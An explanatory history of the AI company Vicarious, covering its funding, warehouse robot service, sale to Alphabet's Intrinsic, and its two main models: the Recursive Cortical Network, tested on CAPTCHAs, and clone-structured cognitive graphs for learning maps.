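# Vicarious, 2010 to 2022: what a brain-inspired attempt at general AI achieved

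## The company from founding to sale: its goals, money and robots

Vicarious was an artificial intelligence company in the San Francisco Bay Area. Dileep George and D. Scott Phoenix founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They proposed to work out the principles on which the brain computes and write them into software. Over twelve years the company raised about $250 million, published two notable models (one of vision, one of how a map can be learned from ambiguous observations) and deployed robots to pack boxes. Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought it in 2022.

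George, the scientist of the pair, had co-founded Numenta, an earlier brain-inspired company, with Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky while finishing a PhD at Stanford, and had served as its chief technology officer. Phoenix, who appears as Scott Brown in 2011 press reports, came from the start-up world. According to the biographies that Vicarious attached to a 2017 funding announcement, he had run Frogmetrics, a touchscreen analytics company, and had been entrepreneur in residence at the venture capital firm Founders Fund.

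What they were betting against was deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Their own preference was for generative models. A generative model is a model of how data come about, and one can use it to recognise, complete or produce examples. Take handwritten letters. A generative model of them might start from a choice of letter, a position, a slant and a pen thickness, and then have a rule that turns those choices into pixels. The choices are latent variables: quantities that nobody observes directly and that one must infer from what is observed. If x is the image and z stands for all the latent variables together, the model specifies p(z), how common each combination is, and p(x|z), how probable the image is given that combination. Recognition means running this backwards with Bayes' rule,

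p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x),

to find the letter and style that best explain the pixels. The rule is simple. The computation usually isn't, because the number of possible combinations is enormous.

A model can also have assumptions built in before it sees any data. Researchers call this "inductive bias", and Vicarious called it "scaffolding". A vision model built on the assumption that objects have outlines does not have to learn this from a million photographs. But the assumption may be wrong, or right only for some kinds of object. Vicarious took its assumptions from neuroscience. The benefit it advertised was data efficiency, meaning that a model needs fewer training examples to reach a given performance. On its website, quoted in *ABB invests in AI startup Vicarious* (Tobe, 2014), the company promised "orders of magnitude less training data" than traditional techniques.

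Vicarious was not trying to copy the brain neuron by neuron. Phoenix told VentureBeat (2017) that the work was like aircraft design, in which an engineer borrows low weight and wing shape from birds but ignores the feathers. In a 2020 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dileep George*, George argued that one needs a theory of what the parts are for. Someone who models a single transistor perfectly and then wires up thousands of them by guesswork, he said, will not end up with a working microprocessor and will have no idea how to debug the result.

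### The goals and their dates

The founders were unusually willing to put dates on things, which makes it possible to check the results against their own expectations.

- February 2011: at launch, the founders planned a system that would recognise objects as well as any human within five years. A body that interacts with the world would come next. Their investors were looking about 15 years ahead, so to roughly 2026.
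- August 2012: George put human-like object recognition three to four years away, which is more or less the same deadline.
- 2015 or 2016: in an interview from about this time, ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine*, Phoenix described the aim as one system that could do the full range of human tasks "using the same training data that humans get". ZDNet reckoned that the first full product might not appear until 2031.
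- March 2020: Vicarious (2020) predicted that in fifteen years robots would be as commonplace and as easy to use as mobile phones.

In the company's last years, the Vicarious home page showed an undated roadmap from industrial applications, through AI for robots and then general-purpose robots, to human-level AI. The paths of SpaceX (from satellite logistics to a Mars colony) and Amazon (from bookshop to "everything store") appeared beside it for comparison.

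Only the object-recognition goal had a deadline that passed while Vicarious was still independent. By early 2016, the company's best-known public evidence of progress towards it was a 2013 announcement that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Solving CAPTCHAs is a much narrower task than recognising objects as well as any human.

The roadmap has no dates, and a company could complete the first step without getting any closer to the last. Amazon started with books and went on to sell almost everything, but many other booksellers never expanded beyond books. Packing boxes with robots counts as progress towards AGI only if the technology is general enough to carry over to other work.

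### The money

The early investors knew they were funding research. In August 2012 Vicarious announced a $15 million round led by Good Ventures, the investment firm of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who joined the board (Vicarious, 2012). Good Ventures had promised to give all its earnings to its charitable foundation. Vicarious had an unusual legal form. ZDNet reported that it was not registered as a for-profit. The "FPC" in its full name, Vicarious FPC Inc, presumably stands for flexible purpose corporation, a Californian type of company that may pursue a stated purpose alongside profit.

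Phoenix said at the time that the company was in no hurry to sell anything. He thought earlier AI projects had found something that worked in one domain and kept refining it, and that each refinement had made the technology narrower. His worry was reasonable, and it is relevant to the company's later work on robots.

Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher took part in a $40 million round in March 2014, according to The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm* (2014). A month later, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Jerry Yang of Yahoo, Janus Friis of Skype and Marc Benioff of Salesforce also invested. Phoenix would not tell TechCrunch how much they had put in, only that it was not "angel-sized". In November 2014 the venture arm of ABB, a Swiss maker of industrial robots, invested $12 million, which by Tobe's account brought the total to $72 million.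 Samsung and the Indian technology company Wipro also invested. In a notice about these two investors, Vicarious (2020) describes the technology as "a very long-term bet".

In July 2017, Khosla Ventures led a $50 million round. VentureBeat reported that Vicarious had raised about $120 million in total and had a staff of 50, and that it would not say who its customers were or how it made money.

After that the record is less complete. The company reported a total of over $150 million in March 2020. It later gave over $250 million on its home page, while its LinkedIn page, updated after the sale, lists over $200 million. Press reports of the sale, such as ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022), use the higher figure. No public source settles which is right, and both could be if the LinkedIn text is older and nobody corrected it. Either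 way, between $80 million and $130 million arrived after the 2017 round, so Vicarious raised a large part of its money, perhaps half, when it was already presenting itself as a robotics business.

### Why robots

Vicarious's standard description of itself changed. In 2012 the company said it was building software that could think and learn like a human, and in the 2017 announcement it said it was developing "general intelligence for robots".

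Vicarious had robots in mind from the beginning, since its 2011 plan already included a body. ABB invested in 2014 to fund research into vision, language and motor control for robotics. In January 2015 Phoenix was imagining machines that would clean up the Fukushima reactor, treat Ebola patients or build on Mars (Mangalindan, 2015, *In development*). In 2017 robots became the company's product, and they were now intended for warehouses.

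George gave a scientific reason for working on robotics: understanding causes and coping with uncertainty matter a great deal in that field, and he claimed his kind of model was good at both. Vinod Khosla, the lead investor, gave a commercial reason. He said robots had been dexterous enough for many jobs for over a decade, but they depended on expensive hand-coded software and high-precision parts. If he was right, robots needed better software, which Vicarious made.

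There was probably some impatience too. Axios' *A stealthy startup says it's building A.I. for robots* (2017) reported that sceptics pointed to the company's few publications and many years without a product. Phoenix answered that Vicarious had always planned to build commercial products, that field tests with customers were close, and that the new $50 million would be enough to get a product to market. Only a year or two earlier, he had told ZDNet that any product would be a "side effect" of the research and would not drive it. The two statements can just about be reconciled, but the emphasis had clearly moved from research towards products. Vicarious did not present the change as giving up on AGI, and it still told job applicants on its home page that its mission was to create AGI.

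### How the robot service worked

The first lines were running by March 2020. The company's pitch was that ordinary industrial robots don't suit manufacturers that change their products every season. These robots take a lot of expert programming, so factories use them for tasks that rarely change, such as welding car bodies. Such manufacturers also cannot justify the price, which according to Vicarious is based on a working life of 17.5 years at 16 hours a day, six days a week.

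Vicarious therefore offered robots as a service, which means supplying robots for a running fee instead of selling them. Much of the work was kitting: gathering several different items into one package, such as a monthly subscription box. Kitting is awkward to automate because the items keep changing. From the company's descriptions, a job went roughly like this:

1. Vicarious studied the customer's process and designed a line for it.
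2. Its engineers built the workflow out of ready-made commands, such as picking an object off a conveyor or inserting it into a fixture, and installed the line.
3. In operation, cameras and vision software found the items in jumbled bins, and the arms picked them up and placed them in boxes that were themselves moving.
4. The customer paid nothing upfront and then a fee for each piece, which covered development, installation, maintenance and support.

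A customer could also take robots for the holiday peak and return them afterward, as Phoenix explained in *Vicarious*, a PYMNTS interview from the first year of the pandemic.

The arrangement suited the customer, but Vicarious had to pay for the hardware and the engineers, and it earned nothing when a line stood idle or failed. A business like that needs capital before revenue comes in, which may help explain the heavy fundraising after 2017.

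There is real evidence that Vicarious reused its technology across tasks. The company listed several jobs its robots did with a single software library: packing make-up and dog toys, assembling parts for circuit boards, loading pallets, sorting goods as they came off a conveyor and tending large metalworking machines. George said in 2020 that the company was also using a vision model from its research, the Recursive Cortical Network, in many of its robot tasks.

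But PYMNTS also reported that Vicarious configured and programmed the robots for each job, so one customer's robots had different capabilities from another's. According to its own case study, Vicarious stationed technical advisers at one site to keep adjusting the system. The tools were general, but people still had to adapt them to each job. That puts the work at the AI for robots stage of the company's roadmap, one step before the general-purpose robot.

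### What customers got

Vicarious published results for a handful of customers. All the figures are its own.

The largest job was for Case Mason, a contract packager that filled PLAY! subscription boxes for the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Vicarious (2021) reported that its robots had packed over 500,000 of these kits, and that Case Mason's kitting cost had fallen by 25% and its labour hours by 80%.

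If labour made up a share s of the old cost per kit and wages stayed the same, cutting labour hours by 80% saved 0.8s of that cost. The total cost fell by only 0.25, so new costs, chiefly the robot fee, must have added back 0.8s − 0.25. That is 55% of the old cost if labour had been all of it, and 23% if labour had been 60% of it. Vicarious would have kept most of the labour saving in the first case and about half in the second. The percentages don't show whether that was enough to cover the company's spending on robots and engineers.

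Pitney Bowes, a shipping and logistics company, used the robots to pack subscription boxes for an online retailer. Vicarious' *Providing 3PLs With A Competitive Edge* (2020) reports that the lines handled about 15 new products and about 200 different kit configurations every month, and that the cost per unit fell by about 35% within a few months. The monthly turnover of products is more interesting than the cost reduction because it bears directly on the claim of adaptability. Kitting was fully automated, but work on automating the stacking of finished boxes on pallets was still in progress. The headline also claims a 35% cut in cycle time, the time taken to complete each unit, but this is unsupported because the text under it never mentions cycle time.

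A third customer, Shastha Foods, cut its labour costs by 27%, according to Vicarious' *Case Studies*.

There appears to be no company figure for revenue, no count of robots in service and no independent account of these results. The business directory Owler, on a page that carries The Robot Report's *Vicarious and GreyOrange announce goods-to-robot solution*, guesses that the company had annual revenue of $5 million to $25 million and 100 to 250 staff. These ranges are too wide and too loosely sourced to rely on heavily. The Case Mason job gives a rough sense of scale. Its fee is not public, but at an assumed $2 a kit, 500,000 kits would have brought in $1 million.

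For comparison, Pitney Bowes and Ambi Robotics (2022) announced a $23 million order in March 2022, to be paid as service fees over four years, or a little under $6 million a year. No order on that scale is on record for Vicarious. The Ambi order shows how much one of Vicarious's own customers was willing to spend on robots as a service once a system had proved successful at a first site. It does not show that Ambi's robots were better than Vicarious's or replaced them, because Ambi, a younger company founded in 2018, made machines for a different job, sorting parcels into mail sacks for local delivery.

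### The sale and afterwards

Intrinsic, an Alphabet company that makes software for industrial robots, bought Vicarious a month later, in April 2022. Intrinsic had left X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects, the year before. Neither side disclosed the price, so it is unclear whether the investors got their money back.

Intrinsic, the robotics company that bought the business, announced that Phoenix and most of the staff would join it, while a smaller research team would join George at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI research laboratory. George later moved to Astera. In *Import AI 293*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2022) found the arrangement slightly strange for a laboratory that had spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence. The split also suggests that the company's commercial value lay mainly in robotics.

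Intrinsic also planned to change the business model. Vicarious had become known for programming robots for its customers and charging by the piece. Intrinsic, where Phoenix became chief product and revenue officer, said the combined team would build a software platform on which other people could develop robot applications. Its first users would be specialists who already program robots for a living.

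The Information reported that Intrinsic laid off 40 people, nearly 20% of its employees, in January 2023. Alphabet was also cutting jobs at Verily, its life-sciences company, that week. A spokesperson said the layoffs at Intrinsic would free resources for priorities that included integrating Vicarious, according to ETV Bharat's *Alphabet robotics division Intrinsic lays off 40 employees* (2023). The number of Vicarious employees among the 40 is not public.

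In November 2025 Intrinsic agreed with Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that builds products for Apple and Nvidia, to deploy AI robots in Foxconn's American factories (Gordon, 2025, *Intrinsic, an Alphabet company, and Nvidia supplier Foxconn will join forces*). On 25 February 2026 Google took Intrinsic into its core operations (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Google brings robotics software company Intrinsic in-house to accelerate physical AI*). Intrinsic remains a distinct group there and plans to work closely with DeepMind and build on Gemini, Google's family of large general models. The remainder of Vicarious's robot business now belongs to a group that relies on deep learning, the approach Vicarious's founders had set out to beat.

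## The Recursive Cortical Network: recognising letters from few examples

The Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) was Vicarious's model of vision and the technology behind its CAPTCHA announcement of 2013. The company did not publish the details until October 2017, in the journal *Science*. CAPTCHAs are a good test because their letters crowd together and overlap. A program has to separate the letters before it can recognise them, but finding the boundaries between them is difficult without a model of what letters look like. RCN is a generative model that separates and recognises letters at the same time by searching for the combination of objects that best explains the pixels.

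### How the model represents a letter

George and his colleagues fixed the model's structure in advance, basing much of it on the visual cortex, and let the model learn the details. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) pairs each main design choice with the neuroscience behind it.

RCN represents shape separately from appearance. One part of the model represents contours, and another represents the surfaces between them as a grid of small patches. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike unless a contour runs between them. The outline of an A is the same whether the letter is black, striped or transparent, so the model needs no new training for a new combination of shape and appearance. People can likewise recognise a chair made of ice the first time they see one. In the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process images, columns of cells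 called blobs respond to patches of surface, while the columns between them, called interblobs, respond mostly to edges at particular angles.

The contour part is a hierarchy, with short line segments at the bottom, corners and curves above them, and whole letters or objects at the top. The visual cortex is arranged similarly, with cells in the early areas responding to local edges and cells in the later ones to whole objects. Each feature is either on or off. Layers of pools sit between the layers of features. A pool is a set of variants of one feature, for example the same line segment moved slightly up, down, left or right. Any member of the pool can serve as part of a corner, so the network can still recognise the corner after small shifts and distortions. Pooling goes back to classic work on the visual cortex, and convolutional networks, the standard neural networks for images, also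 use it.

With pools alone, every segment of an A could move independently, and a scatter of disconnected strokes would count as an A. RCN therefore links neighbouring pools with lateral connections that allow only compatible choices. When one segment shifts to the left, the next has to shift with it so that the contour stays continuous. In the visual cortex, long lateral connections join columns of cells that respond to similar angles, and a cell responds more strongly to an edge when other edges line up with it on either side.

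A short curve may belong to an O, a D or a B, and each letter continues it differently. So RCN keeps a separate copy of the feature for each larger shape, and each copy has its own lateral connections. The authors think the brain may do something similar with groups of neurons that descend from the same parent cell and respond to the same angle.

### How it recognises one

Recognition uses belief propagation, an algorithm in which each variable repeatedly passes messages to its neighbours about how likely it is to be on. In outline it runs like this:

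1. In a forward pass, evidence travels up from the pixels and proposes objects. This pass is fast and generous, and some of its proposals are false.
2. A backward pass starts from the strongest proposals and works down, with the lateral connections, to find which contours belong to each object. This separates the object from its background.
3. Proposals that rely on the same contours compete for them, and the passes repeat until one overall explanation wins.

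In a crowded word, the strokes of "un" can look like an "m". The forward pass may strongly favour "m", and only the surrounding letters show that "un" is the better reading. The biological counterpart of this correction is feedback in the cortex, where connections run in both directions. Neuroscientists have linked the downward connections to separating figures from their background.

Researchers call this competition "explaining away". A small example comes from George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2025), in *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*. There are three features, a, b and c, and three pixels, f, e and g. Feature a turns on f and e, b turns on all three pixels, and c turns on e and g. A pixel is on if at least one of its features is on. Now suppose that all three pixels are on, and that each feature has a prior probability of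 0.1, independently of the others. Five combinations of features could have produced this image:

| Features that are on | Weight |
|---|---|
| b | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| a and c | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| a and b | 0.009 |
| b and c | 0.009 |
| a, b and c | 0.001 |

Feature b alone is nine times as likely as a and c together, because it requires one unlikely event instead of two. If each feature has a prior probability of p, the ratio is (1 − p)/p, so the preference for the simpler explanation weakens as p approaches one half. The weights add up to 0.109, which gives b alone a probability of about 74%.

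Message passing reaches the same answer in stages. It first assumes that every feature is off, so the evidence from the pixels flows to all three and turns them on. Each feature then sends a message back down. Because b accounts for every pixel, a and c receive less evidence in the next round and switch off. The full model uses a noisy version of the rule, in which a feature sometimes fails to turn on its pixel and a pixel sometimes comes on by chance.

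Belief propagation can settle on a wrong answer in a network with loops, such as RCN. Vicarious's researchers found that the order in which messages travel matters a great deal, and that an order modelled on the timing of activity in the cortex worked better.

### The 2013 announcement

Vicarious (2013) announced success rates of "up to 90%" on CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others. Security researchers consider a type of CAPTCHA broken once a program can solve 1% of them. The company released a video but no paper. George told Scientific American (*Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*) that publishing was "very constraining" because it makes researchers plan for the next paper and think only a year ahead. Phoenix added that the company did not want to give spammers ideas.

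Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had already received as many as 50 claims to have beaten it. He thought Vicarious's approach was in line with current thinking but said it was hard to tell how much it improved on other work. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning then at New York University, called the announcement AI hype of the worst kind. A mailing-list thread, *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'* (2013), contains his objections and George's replies.

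LeCun argued that nobody except spammers and security researchers cared about breaking CAPTCHAs. George replied that they contain many of the problems that make vision hard in general. LeCun also objected that it is easy to claim success on one's own dataset, because nobody else can beat the result. George offered a download of the 10,000 reCAPTCHA images on which he said the system had scored 90%. LeCun said that recognising objects in photographs is much harder, and that a company with a real advance should show it on a standard benchmark such as ImageNet. George answered that RCN recognised objects too and that benchmark results would follow. LeCun also said that a 20-year-old system could already separate and recognise strings of characters. George thought the letters in that system's demonstration were too well spaced to count.

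LeCun's doubts about the importance of the task soon looked more justified. In December 2013, *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reported that a Google network trained on millions of CAPTCHA images had read the hardest reCAPTCHA puzzles with 99.8% accuracy. After that, solving CAPTCHAs was no longer remarkable in itself, but Vicarious could still claim to do it with very little data.

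### The 2017 experiments

The *Science* paper tested that claim. For reCAPTCHA, RCN learned from five undistorted examples of each character in the Georgia typeface, according to *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs*, a news report from the day of publication. The researchers then gave it distorted CAPTCHAs and counted an answer as correct only if every character was right. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that a single model scored 66.6% on reCAPTCHA, 64.4% on BotDetect, 57.4% on Yahoo and 57.1% on PayPal.

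These figures are well below the 90% announced in 2013 because, according to the same company post, RCN reaches up to 90% only when the researchers tune a model to one style of CAPTCHA. The 2013 figure was therefore a best case, though the announcement listed several providers beside it without indicating that each might need its own tuning.

For comparison, the researchers trained a convolutional network on 2.3 million reCAPTCHA images. It solved 89.9%, far more than the general RCN model. But when they increased the spacing between letters slightly, its accuracy fell sharply, while RCN's held up. Vicarious made the images for this test itself, but the result is plausible because *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) independently found that networks trained on artificial CAPTCHAs were accurate but brittle. Unlike Vicarious, it made the networks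 more robust by improving the artificial CAPTCHAs.

The *Science* paper reported a 50,000-fold difference in training data. Five examples of each of 26 letters would make 130 images, and 2.3 million is only about 18,000 times that, so the larger figure presumably comes from counting every letter in a CAPTCHA separately.

RCN also did better than the leading deep-learning method on a standard benchmark for reading text in photographs of everyday scenes, with 300 times less training data. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, its performance suffered much less than a convolutional network's from kinds of noise that were absent from training. It could also draw new versions of a character after seeing one example. Brenden Lake of New York University, who worked on similar problems but not on this paper, told Axios in *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* (2017)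 that RCN was definitely grasping some important structure in the letters. He was less sure that its drawings could pass for human ones.

The paper answered several of the 2013 objections. It described the method, went through peer review and came with code and data. It used two standard benchmarks and showed that RCN could handle crowded letters. It also gave von Ahn the comparison he had lacked, at least for text, but it did not answer LeCun's point about photographs of objects.

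Publishing the data also allowed others to beat the result. Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed did so about a year later in *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). They used 475 of Vicarious's reCAPTCHA images for training, another 25 for checking progress and 5,000 for testing.

| Reader | Training data | reCAPTCHAs fully correct |
|---|---|---|
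| RCN | Five clean examples per character | 66.6% |
| Comparison network in *Science* | 2.3 million CAPTCHAs | 89.9% |
| Yousef and colleagues, plain images | 475 CAPTCHAs | 78.3% |
| Yousef and colleagues, deeper network with artificially varied images | 475 CAPTCHAs | 87.7% |
| People | None specific to the task | 87.4% |

The new network used images at half of RCN's resolution and had to distinguish capital from small letters, which RCN did not have to do. This badly weakens the claim that deep learning needs vast amounts of data for the task. The comparison still isn't quite fair to RCN, which was trained on clean type, whereas the network was trained on real examples of the style in the test. Yousef and colleagues also did not repeat the spacing test or try one trained model on several CAPTCHA styles, where Vicarious had claimed RCN's main advantage. They also used human knowledge, stretching,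 bending and inverting the training images at random because they knew that such changes leave the text the same, while Vicarious had put comparable knowledge into the model.

Distorted characters remained difficult for general models long afterwards. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) compared general AI agents that operate a computer through its screen with versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, given extra training on CAPTCHAs. In these March 2026 results, the general agents did much worse, especially on tasks that involved reading distorted text, judging positions precisely or making continuous movements. In successful attempts, one of the specially trained models took 1.33 steps on average, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took 2.23. Modern CAPTCHAs mix several skills, so the comparison doesn't isolate reading, and newer general models have come out since. The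 results still suggest that Vicarious had picked a problem that making models larger did not, alone, quickly solve. But the researchers improved performance by further training an existing network with no brain-derived structure.

### Letters and objects

RCN did not reach the 2011 goal of recognising objects as well as people do, and there appears to be no published test of it on ImageNet or a similarly large collection of natural images. Vicarious lists four kinds of CAPTCHA and three versions of MNIST as the datasets for the *Science* paper. The scene-text benchmark used real photographs, but the task was to read the writing in them. The 2020 review by George and colleagues includes an example of RCN parsing a real-world image, but the example gives no measure of accuracy.

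Letters suit a model of this kind because they are flat and almost completely defined by their outlines. A cat's outline, by contrast, changes whenever it turns round or curls up, and much of what identifies a cat is its fur and colour. In 2025 George and colleagues still listed perceiving depth with two eyes and using information over time as possible extensions.

George acknowledged to Axios in 2017 that much more work remained before systems like RCN could do what deep learning was already good at. Deep learning had meanwhile come closer to the 2011 goal. As Bowers and colleagues (2022) point out, deep networks now exceed human performance on some object-recognition benchmarks, while models from psychology typically cannot identify objects in natural images. RCN had no comparable benchmark score, though a high score does not mean that a system sees as humans do.

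### What came of RCN

There is little evidence that other groups built on RCN. The clearest outside use is by Yousef and colleagues, who treated its results as a benchmark to beat. Spanier (2018), who reviewed the paper for Computer Vision News, liked that it departed from the prevailing approach by using only methods from before 2006 and having an internal logic that readers could follow. He also said RCN was more precise than deep learning on CAPTCHAs, but the comparison network's score of 89.9% contradicts this.

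Most of the follow-up came from the researchers who developed RCN and their colleagues. Vicarious used the model in its robots and the idea of context-specific copies in its later work on maps. Lavin, Guntupalli and Lázaro-Gredilla used the model to study the brain in *Explaining Visual Cortex Phenomena using Recursive Cortical Network*. In the 2025 theory, six researchers at DeepMind go much further and consider which cells would carry out each of RCN's computations if the brain performs them.

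In the theory, a whole column of cortical cells represents one on-or-off variable, such as "there is a vertical edge here" or "there is a letter B". Its layers handle different messages. Layer 4 collects evidence from below, and layers 2 and 3 check it against neighbouring contours and do the pooling. Layer 5 combines the evidence with expectations from above, and layer 6 sends expectations to the level below.

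George places explaining away in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex and between cortical areas. In his account, inhibitory cells there suppress evidence that another feature already accounts for. He said on Brain Inspired's *BI 093 Dileep George* that the model could not work without this step and that there was nowhere else to put it. This argument by elimination is only as strong as the assumption that the brain runs something like RCN.

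The theory makes predictions that experiments could check. Much of the wiring between layers within a column should develop without learning, while the sideways connections between columns should depend on experience. Attention to an object should reduce activity for background features in particular layers. The theory differs from common versions of predictive coding, in which the brain subtracts what it expects from what it receives. In RCN, activity that fits the overall interpretation survives, while conflicting activity fades.

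George and colleagues showed that RCN reproduces several known visual effects. After learning regular shapes, it fills in illusory edges where people see them. These edges depend on the backward pass, so they appear later than real ones, as they do in recordings from the visual cortex. RCN also recognises an object more easily when something covers part of it than when that part is missing. This is because it counts a missing part as evidence against the object but treats a covered part as unknown.

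These matches are encouraging, but neuroscientists already knew of the effects, so they are weaker support than a successful new prediction would be. The paper's evidence consists of simulations and earlier findings, and the paper describes its circuit as a starting point for further experiments.

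## Clone-structured cognitive graphs: learning a map from ambiguous observations

Vicarious's second notable model addresses a different problem, which is how to tell where one is when different places look the same. Someone who steps out of a lift into one of several identical hotel corridors cannot tell which floor they are on by looking at the carpet. They need context, such as which button they pressed. A robot among identical warehouse aisles has the same problem.

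Animals cope well with this, and much of the research on how they do it concerns the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that also matters for memory. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported place cells there, neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular spot. *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning* (Bingman, 2025) calls this discovery a watershed for cognitive neuroscience, but notes that O'Keefe and Dostrovsky already knew position was not the only influence on these cells. Many neuroscientists think place cells belong to a cognitive map, a mental representation of how places are connected that lets an animal plan routes and take shortcuts.

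The clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG) is a proposal for how a brain or a machine could learn a cognitive map from a stream of observations and actions. George, Rikhye and colleagues introduced it in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (*Nature Communications*, 2021). Later papers call it a clone-structured causal graph.

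### How the model works

A CSCG is a kind of hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states that each produce an observation. The next state depends only on the current one. In an ordinary hidden Markov model, any state may produce any observation with some probability, but in a CSCG each observation has its own set of hidden states, called clones, that always produce it. If twelve squares of a room are brown, the model needs twelve clones of "brown" to represent them separately. These clones differ only in what tends to come before and after them. RCN similarly kept a separate copy of a curve for each letter that might contain it.

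The probability of a whole sequence is

P(x(1), …, x(N), a(1), …, a(N−1)) = Σ P(z(1)) Π P(z(n+1), a(n) | z(n)).

Here N is the number of observations, x(n) is the observation at step n, a(n) is the action taken after it, and z(n) is the hidden clone at that step. P(z(1)) is the probability of starting in clone z(1). P(z(n+1), a(n) | z(n)) is the probability that an agent in clone z(n) takes action a(n) and arrives in clone z(n+1). The product Π runs over the steps from n = 1 to N − 1. The sum Σ runs over every path in which each z(n) is a clone of x(n). The formula has no separate term for the observations because a clone always produces its own observation. Only the transition probabilities and the starting probabilities have to be learned.

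To see why clones help, suppose the data consist of two equally common sequences, x-b-y and p-b-q, with no actions. If b has only one state, the model's prediction after b can't depend on what came before b. After x-b it predicts y and q with probability 0.5 each, so it gives the sequence x-b-q, which never occurs, a probability of 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If b has two clones instead, then in the best solution x leads to b1 and b1 to y, while p leads to b2 and b2 to q. For x-b-y, the path through b1 contributes 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 to the sum, and the path through b2 contributes nothing. After x-b, the model predicts y with probability 1. If both sequences had ended in y, one clone would have been enough.

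Expectation-maximisation finds this solution by alternating between two steps. The expectation step uses the current transitions to estimate how likely each clone was at each point in the data. The maximisation step resets the transitions to match those estimates. The clones must start out slightly different, because identical clones would stay identical. Suppose x leads to b1 and b1 leads to y with probability 0.6 each, and p leads to b2 and b2 leads to q with the same probability. For the sequence x-b-y, the path through b1 has a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the path through b2 has a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The expectation step therefore gives b1 a probability of 0.36/0.52, or 0.69, for that b, and the maximisation step raises the 0.6 transition probabilities to 0.69. Further rounds raise them to 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998.

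Tying each clone to one observation also greatly reduces the computation needed for learning. With 20 observations and 20 clones of each, there are 400 hidden states. Training an ordinary hidden Markov model of that size involves calculations for 400 × 400 = 160,000 possible transitions at every step of a sequence. A CSCG needs them for only 20 × 20 = 400, because the two observations on either side of the step rule out all the others.

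### Experiments in simulated rooms

The first test was a 6 × 8 grid of squares in only four colours. A simulated agent took 50,000 random steps through it. The agent observed the colour of its square and a number for each move, but not which direction the number stood for. The CSCG recovered the layout, and decoding the walk showed that it used exactly 48 clones, one per square.

That is about a thousand steps per place, which seems far from the data efficiency Vicarious advertised. Four colours is a hard case, though, and George and colleagues found that learning became easier with more distinct observations. The model also recovered the layout of a 6 × 8 room in which only the squares near the walls looked different from the rest. In a 9 × 11 room of this kind, it mapped the edges well but could not tell some of the middle squares apart.

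Another experiment used two 8 × 6 rooms that overlapped in a 3 × 3 corner patch. The agent took a separate 10,000-step walk in each room and never crossed between them. The first room also contained a decoy, a second patch that looked identical to the shared one. The CSCG joined the rooms at the correct patch, kept the decoy separate and could plan routes from one room into the other. Its predictions were perfect once it had seen enough to locate itself. The two walks are equally consistent with two separate rooms that happen to contain the same pattern. Joining them is a reasonable guess that favours the simpler map, but it could be wrong in a building with repeated floor plans.

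A learned layout can also reduce the learning needed in a new room. After training a CSCG on a 10,000-step walk in one 6 × 8 room, the researchers put the agent in another room with the same shape but different observations. They froze the transitions, so the model had to relearn only which observation went with which clone. After 20 steps along the edge, it could plan the shortest way back to the start through squares the agent had never visited, though it could not predict what the agent would see there. When the researchers blocked the route, it found another. The model needed far fewer steps than it was given in the first room, but the researchers had supplied the right layout, so it did not have to work out that the two rooms had the same shape.

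To plan a route, the agent sends messages outward through the graph from its current clone until they reach the goal, and a backward pass then recovers the actions that lead there. In a larger maze of 16 rooms, a standard clustering method divided the learned graph into rooms and groups of rooms. The agent could then plan between groups first, then between rooms and finally within them, which reduced the search.

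### Explaining place cells

Many cells in the hippocampus respond to more than an animal's location. Some fire on a stretch of corridor only when the rat is following one of two routes that share it. Others fire most strongly on a particular lap of a track. A cell's place field, the area in which it fires, may stretch, split or disappear when experimenters alter the room.

In *Space is a latent sequence*, Vasudeva Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022) propose one explanation for most of this. In their view, a place cell responds to the sequence of observations that leads to a place, and it appears to mark the place itself because experimenters plot its activity on a map. They compared CSCG simulations with eleven findings from earlier experiments.

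One of these concerns rooms that change shape. A clone might be active midway between two walls, four steps from each. If the room becomes longer, two places partly fit, one four steps from the left wall and the other four steps from the right. The clone's field then splits in two, as real place fields do. The theory also explains why the left part is more active when the rat runs to the right. The rat has just come from the left wall, so the recent sequence matches. A rival model based purely on distances from walls does not predict this effect of direction.

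In another experiment, rats in four connected rooms changed their routes when doors were locked, but their place fields stayed the same, which puzzled the researchers. In a CSCG, locking a door removes a few transitions, which is enough to change a planned route. But it barely affects the sequences of observations that lead to most places, so the place fields stay the same.

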